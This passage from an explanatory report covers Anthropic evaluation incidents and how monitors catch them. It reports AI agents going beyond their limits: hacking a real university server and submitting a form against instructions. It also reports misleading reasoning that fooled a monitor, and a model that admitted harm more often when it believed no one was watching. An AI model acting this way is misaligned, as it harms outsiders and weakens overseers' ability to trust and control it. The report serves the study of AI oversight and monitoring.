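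| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with the reasoning | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Enough to flag the incident |
| Offline, without the reasoning | About 50% | No figure | Probably too little to flag it |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |

Mythos 5's reasoning wrongly described the environment as simulated, which led the offline monitor, also a language model, to classify the actions as permitted. If the 1 per cent flag rate applies to the whole run of about 1,880 actions, that is about 19 flags, but Anthropic judges that the monitor would probably still have missed the incident.

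The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm. The model's actions looked like those of a normal exercise, which is probably also why auto mode blocked so few of them. A monitor that ignored the reasoning would have done worse on this incident, though it would have done better on Mythos 5.

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence for raising an alarm than for cancelling one. A monitor should take it seriously when an agent writes that it is attacking a real company, but if the agent writes that the company is simulated, the monitor should check this by other means, such as tracing where the connection leads.

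What an agent says can also depend on who it expects to read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to one question, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Training on a model's written reasoning could also teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but discovered that it had accidentally trained on the written reasoning in a fraction of runs.

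Monitoring actions can also block legitimate work. The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents they were tested on, but they raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, while reading the instructions, so they would have stopped the exercises altogether. Anthropic's new blocking monitor has a narrower target and reliably caught the same behaviour, but its engineers already knew about these incidents, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones.

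### Agents without a complete specification

A capture-the-flag exercise specifies the goal but leaves the method open. The sentence "You do not have internet access" described the environment and did not forbid anything, so an agent that went online did not break a rule in that sentence. It is unclear whether the agent failed if we consider only its written instructions, but it clearly failed given that the exercise was meant to measure hacking ability without hurting anyone.

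Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet." This instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open, and a monitor can check whether the agent obeys it.

Instructions cannot cover everything an open-ended agent might do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious cases with minimal impact. In one, a model met an error in a university's online analysis tool, then exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. Someone who asks for a scientific analysis is unlikely to think of forbidding this. In another case, a model submitted an online form although its instructions told it to stop before doing so. A monitor could easily check that specific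 rule, but recognising the misuse of the server requires a broader judgement about what the user would accept.

Anthropic has restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This protects outsiders without anyone having to define correct behaviour in advance, but it limits what Anthropic can test. It has stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline.
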